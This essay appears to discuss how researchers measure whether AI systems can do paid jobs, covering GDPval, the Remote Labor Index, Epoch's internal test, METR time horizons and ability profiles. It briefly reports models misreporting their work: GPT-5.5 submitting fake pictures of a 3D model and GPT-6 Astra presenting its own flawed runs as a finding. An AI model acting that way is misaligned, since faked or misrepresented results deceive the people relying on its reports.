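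One weakness of the share of occupations is that it depends on how finely the list is divided. Frey and Osborne rated home health aides at 0.39 and personal care aides at 0.74, on opposite sides of their cutoff. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now reports them as one occupation of 4.3 million people. Merging two titles reduces the number of occupations on the list without changing how many people do the work.

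Counting workers avoids that problem but depends on whom the survey covers. The government's figures leave out the self-employed and people employed by private households, so they include a cleaner who works for a hotel but not one hired directly by a family. They also omit most of agriculture, which makes them a poor source for counting the farm workers on Nilsson's list.

Like Nilsson's fraction, the worker and wage shares can fall as machines take over jobs. A scorer comparing different years therefore has to use the same list of occupations and the same year's employment and wage figures throughout.

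## Testing AI systems on paid work, 2025 and 2026

The OECD's experts had to guess whether a machine could do tasks such as perming hair. A more reliable method is to give the machine some work and ask people in the trade to grade the result. For a long time there was little reason to do this, because the tests would have been expensive and the machines would have failed. By 2025, language models could open files, write code and produce spreadsheets and slides, and researchers began giving them work that people had done for pay.

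Three large studies tested models from roughly the same period on paid work. The top success rate was 2.5 percent in one study and more than 70 percent in another. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers defined a piece of work and what they counted as success.

### Work samples from 44 occupations

OpenAI's test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), is named after gross domestic product. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of the US economy. From each sector, the researchers chose the five or so mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages.

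To select mostly digital occupations, GDPval used a language model to classify each occupation's O*NET tasks as digital or non-digital. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60 percent of its work, weighted by the tasks' relevance, importance and frequency. Up to 40 percent of the work in a GDPval occupation may therefore be non-digital.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing each on something they had produced at work. A task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a product such as a legal memo, a sales forecast or a set of slides. Each task takes a professional about seven hours on average. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published results come from a subset of 220, five for each occupation.

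Other professionals from the same occupation then received the request with two or more unlabeled pieces of work, one by a human expert, and ranked them. Each comparison took more than an hour. The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a machine, because xAI's model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models. Graders rated its work as good as the expert's or better in 47.6 percent of comparisons. GPT-5, made by OpenAI, which also published the test, scored about 39 percent. Both models are now more than a year old, and OpenAI's models had been improving steadily on GDPval, so the models of late 2026 would probably score much higher.

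Matching an expert is also a higher standard than Nilsson's. The researchers asked additional graders how bad GPT-5's work was when it lost to the expert's, and the most common answer was that it was acceptable but not as good. About 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Since GPT-5 lost about 61 percent of its comparisons, roughly 18 percent of its work (0.61 × 0.29) was unfit to use. GPT-5 therefore scores 39 percent if its work has to equal an expert's, and about 80 percent if it only has to be acceptable.

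### Whole freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built a much harder test, the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They bought finished projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, for an average of $41 each. After discarding more than half of them and adding some from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis.

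Each project comes with the client's brief, any files the freelancer needed, and the finished work. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few had taken more than 100 hours, which raised the average to 28.9 hours.

Three trained evaluators compared the AI system's work with the freelancer's and decided by majority whether "a reasonable client" would accept it as the work they had ordered. Unlike GDPval's graders, they knew which version was the human's, which may have made them harsher. They agreed with each other 94 percent of the time, but agreement is easy when almost all the AI's work fails, and Mazeika and his colleagues expect it to drop as the systems improve.

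In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. GPT-5 completed 1.7 percent. Many of the failures were basic. Some systems delivered files that would not open, an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, or a house that looked different from one view to the next. Manus's six projects were cheaper than average. They had cost $1,720 out of a total of $143,991, so Manus did 1.2 percent of the work by value.

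By July 2026 the best score had risen more than sixfold. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 16.1 percent of the projects it tried, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 (8.3 percent) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (6.3 percent). US export controls interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects, but Fable 5 would still have scored 14.6 percent if it had failed all the rest.

Part of the improvement came from adding a second AI agent that acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back until it approved the result or the money ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project and the others only $50, so the comparison between models is not entirely fair. Both limits were below the $200 that the median project had cost.

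The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with AI, and found that the automated grader overrated GPT-5.5's results almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, which an evaluator could discover only by opening the model itself and looking at its shape.

### Thousands of short tasks

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, posted in April 2026 and revised in July, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues covered far more occupations with much smaller pieces of work. They started with the tasks in O*NET and kept those where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save a worker at least 10 percent of the time, which excluded purely physical tasks. They wrote one or two concrete examples of each of 6,648 tasks and gave each example to five of the study's 41 language models.

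People with experience of the work graded the answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would probably see them. A 7 meant the manager could use the answer without editing it, an 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better. The graders had no human answers for comparison.

Across all 41 models, 60 percent of the answers got at least a 7, about 50 percent got at least an 8, and 27 percent got a 9. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the success rate of leading models rose from about 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The study has no results for models released after that.

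Models succeeded at 67 percent of the tasks in cleaning and grounds maintenance but only 50 percent in law. The study included only the part of a cleaner's work that involves text, such as planning or record-keeping, so these scores do not show that a chatbot is closer to doing a cleaner's whole job than a lawyer's.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Worker ratings of O*NET tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
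| Source of the work | Professionals' own past work | Finished freelance projects | Examples written from O*NET's task list |
| Range | 44 mostly digital occupations | 23 categories of freelance work | 6,648 tasks from nearly all kinds of occupation |
| Graders | Professionals in the same occupation | Three trained evaluators | People with experience of the work |
| Human comparison | An expert's work, unlabeled | The freelancer's work, labeled | None |
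| Standard | As good as the expert's or better | A reasonable client would accept it | A manager could use it unedited |
| Best results | 47.6% (2025) | 2.5% (October 2025); 16.1% (July 2026) | Over 70% on 1.5-hour tasks (late 2025) |

### Why the scores differ so much

In 2025, GPT-5 scored 39 percent on GDPval and 1.7 percent on the Remote Labor Index. One reason for the gap is that the two tests contain different kinds of work. GDPval has a lot of writing and analysis, which language models were already good at. Mazeika and his colleagues deliberately included a lot of design, video and architecture in the Remote Labor Index, where a model has to check its output visually for mistakes.

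A whole project can also fail in more ways. Someone who orders an animated advertisement needs the drawings, voice and music to fit together, and will probably reject it if the voice sounds robotic, even if everything else is good. In GDPval, a professional has already narrowed the work to a single task and explained what is wanted. When OpenAI's researchers shortened the requests by more than half, leaving out details such as where to find the data in the files, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

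The two benchmarks also use different grading methods. On GDPval, a score near 50 percent means parity with the expert, because two equally good experts would each win about half of their comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, a freelancer who did as well as the original one would score close to 100 percent. GDPval's graders agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time, so some of the models' wins and losses depended on who graded them.

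The Remote Labor Index is closer to Nilsson's "acceptably performed". A logo, for example, has to be one the client can use, but it doesn't have to be better than another designer's. The index also gives no credit for completing most of a project, just as the employment test gives none for doing most of a job. It is slightly stricter than Nilsson's standard, because the AI's work has to satisfy the brief at least as well as the freelancer's did. The passing grade of 7 used by Mertens and colleagues is even closer to his wording, but they applied it to single answers of no more than 700 words, and very few jobs consist of writing one answer.

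### Twenty tasks and one job

O*NET lists roughly twenty tasks for a typical occupation. Suppose a machine does each of them correctly 95 percent of the time, which is better than the best overall score in any of these studies. Suppose also that its failures are independent, meaning that failing at one task makes it neither more nor less likely to fail at another. The chance that it does all twenty correctly is

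0.95 × 0.95 × … × 0.95 (twenty times) = 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or about 36 percent. For a 95 percent chance of doing all twenty correctly, it would need to succeed at each one about 99.7 percent of the time.

Mertens and his colleagues project that, if progress continues at its recent pace, leading models will succeed at most of the study's text tasks 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030. They regard this as a fast scenario. Even at 97 percent, a model would complete all twenty tasks without a failure only 54 percent of the time.

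Real failures are not independent, so machines with the same success rate on each task can differ greatly in how often they complete the full set. A machine might do all twenty tasks correctly for nineteen days and fail at all of them on the twentieth, perhaps because the office has switched to a type of file it can't open. It would succeed at each task 95 percent of the time and complete the full set 95 percent of the time. Another machine might fail at one task every day, a different one each time. It would also succeed at each task 95 percent of the time, but it would never complete the set. An average of 95 percent could also mean that the machine always fails at the same task, and an employer would have to keep a person for that task.

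Mistakes can also cause other mistakes. If a paralegal copies down the wrong court date, she may do the rest of her work perfectly and still file everything late. But workers also catch some of their own errors. A machine that noticed and fixed half of its failures would raise its success rate on each task from 95 to 97.5 percent, and its chance of completing all twenty tasks to 60 percent. Error correction is probably why the AI client helped so much on the Remote Labor Index.

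Employers don't usually demand a perfect run, since human receptionists also forget things. If the employer will tolerate one failure in twenty tasks, the machine with independent failures has a 74 percent chance of an acceptable result, about twice its chance of a perfect one. How far task scores fall short of a job therefore depends on which failures the employer can tolerate, which an average score doesn't show.

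The research group Epoch AI tested leading models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the work by its standards for human employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. But Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

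The missing 35 percent was often the difficult part. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An employee who did this would have done most of the steps correctly but produced a false result.

Epoch had removed the task of making a basic chart from its test because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first attempt. The group now partly automates that step. Machines seem likely to enter many desk jobs this way, one task at a time, but the employment test would not reflect any of this progress until a machine could do every task in a job.

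### How long a task models can finish

METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which its success rate is 50%. The model may finish such a task in only a few minutes.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that public models now reach up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks.

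This is very fast progress, but a model with a time horizon of 27 hours completes only about half of the tasks that take a person that long. An employee who finished only half of her three-day assignments would soon lose her job. METR also publishes time horizons for 80 percent success but not for 99 percent, which is closer to what many employers expect. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring 99 percent would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few faulty ones could distort the result. It also reports that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it.

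The number of hours is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. But people vary widely in how long they take, and a consistent error as large as that variation would multiply or divide every time horizon by 2.3. A figure of 27 hours could then be anything from about 12 to 62.

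Models are weaker when a task requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This weakness matters for most desk jobs on Nilsson's list, because programmers, paralegals and financial examiners all make decisions that nobody can check automatically.

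Outside software, task length seems to matter much less. Mertens and his colleagues found that a model that succeeds at 60 percent of tasks of one length succeeds at about 53 percent of tasks ten times as long. Under the much steeper relationship they calculated from METR's earlier data, it would succeed at only about 34 percent. 新智元 likewise reports that the time a freelancer had needed for a project on the Remote Labor Index was a poor predictor of its difficulty for AI. A 27-hour horizon in software is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could plan a convention.

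*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* is named for two patterns of AI progress. In a crashing wave, success falls steeply as tasks get longer, so an improved model can quickly go from failing to succeeding at a whole range of longer tasks, with little warning for the people who do them. In a rising tide, success falls slowly with length, so an improved model gets a little better at short and long tasks alike. Mertens and his colleagues found a rising tide in nearly every kind of work, and think it gives workers and governments several years to prepare.

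Doubling times can mislead when success rates vary so little with task length. In the study's data, the length of task that models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's data. Yet the success rate rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year, and the best models of 2025 reached 80 percent only on tasks of about five minutes or less. The doubling time and the yearly rise in success rate describe the same progress, but the success rate is more useful to an employer.

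### What a sample of work leaves out

In all three studies, the system gets its instructions at the start and no human boss ever corrects it, so a model could get a perfect score without being able to learn on the job. A new proofreader, by contrast, makes mistakes in her first month because she doesn't know that the publisher avoids semicolons, but she has learned this by her sixth. Learning was a serious weakness of the models these studies first tested, as GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks's battery suggests.

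The studies also leave out most dealings with other people. Mazeika and his colleagues excluded projects that required talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work that required a team, such as project management. GDPval has no tasks that depend on communication between people. A meeting planner, one of the jobs Nilsson listed, spends much of her time negotiating with hotels and calming speakers. Even if a machine wrote her budgets and schedules perfectly, these studies would not show whether it could do that part of the job.

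Responsibility is harder to test. When GPT-5.5 submitted its fake pictures, it lost one project out of 240. A freelancer caught doing the same might lose all future work from that client. On GDPval, about 3 percent of the GPT-5 losses that graders rated were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. That is roughly one task in 55, or one every ten weeks or so for an employee who spends seven hours on each task. Few employers would keep someone who made such mistakes that often, however good the rest of her work was. OpenAI did not have the experts' own work graded for catastrophic mistakes, so it is unclear how much better they would have done.

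None of the studies followed a system for months. The longest task in GDPval's graded subset takes an expert 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of full-time work. Nilsson required a full year of his office robot, and a test of that length would suit desk jobs too. Over a year, a library assistant may have to deal with a flood in March, a new catalog in June and a colleague who leaves in September without explaining where things are kept.

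### Matching abilities to work

New models come out every few months, so testing every model on every task in every job would never end. In August, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) proposed measuring the abilities of AI systems and the demands of work separately, then comparing them, in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. Because work changes much more slowly than the models do, only the abilities of each new model need measuring. Hernández-Orallo, who had recommended testing abilities in his work for the OECD, is a co-author.

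Researchers assembled 19,535 questions from existing AI tests and had two language models rate how much each question relied on abilities such as memory, planning and understanding other people. They then used a statistical model to estimate the levels of six AI systems on eight broad abilities, based on which questions each system got right and wrong.

For the work, they asked 410 employees in six areas, from warehouses to customer service, to choose the five most important activities in their jobs. For each activity, the employees imagined building a robot helper and divided 100 points among the five abilities it would need most. These points became the weights in the score:

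suitability = (level of ability 1)^(weight 1) × (level of ability 2)^(weight 2) × …

where the weights add up to 1. The formula makes a weak ability count heavily. Suppose an activity depends equally on language and planning, and a system has a level of 16 in language and 1 in planning. An ordinary average would give it 8.5, but this formula gives it 4. Prunty and his colleagues can also adjust the formula until the weakest ability alone decides the score, which would be 1. This suits a job like a receptionist's, where excellent phone manners do not make up for forgetting who is coming in.

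The scores compare systems with each other and are not probabilities of success. A system that scores 4 suits the activity better than one that scores 3, but it may still not be good enough for an employer to use. Prunty and his colleagues recommend using the scores to choose which systems to try out at work, much as an employer uses an aptitude test to decide whom to interview.

The method also has important gaps. The two language models disagreed so much about which questions required prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later, that the researchers had to drop it from the ability profiles. Workers need this ability for tasks such as calling a patient back at three o'clock. The questions were mostly easy, and none reached the top level of difficulty on any of the eight abilities, so the profiles may not distinguish well between very strong systems. The list covers only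 mental abilities, so a system could get a high score for warehouse work without being able to lift a box.

### How much of the list the tests cover

GDPval's 44 occupations are about 5 percent of the 831 in the government wage statistics that OpenAI started from. They account for a much larger share of wages because they are common and well paid, with workers earning about $3 trillion a year in total. But the tests cover only part of the work in each occupation. The 220 graded tasks involve 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks for these occupations, or 14 percent.

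Upwork's categories don't correspond to occupations, so there is no good way to place the Remote Labor Index on the same list. The 6,648 tasks that Mertens and his colleagues used come to about 35 percent of the 18,838 tasks in the current version of O*NET. They include tasks from nearly every kind of occupation, but for many occupations they cover only the paperwork.

Five of the 22 jobs in Nilsson's sample are mainly desk-based. If that sample is typical, tests of computer work could at best show whether machines can do about a quarter of the jobs on a full list. These studies have not shown even that, because none of them tested a machine on a whole job. A machine with a perfect score in all three would be a very promising candidate for work as a proofreader or financial examiner, but someone would still have to employ it for a year to find out whether it could do the job.
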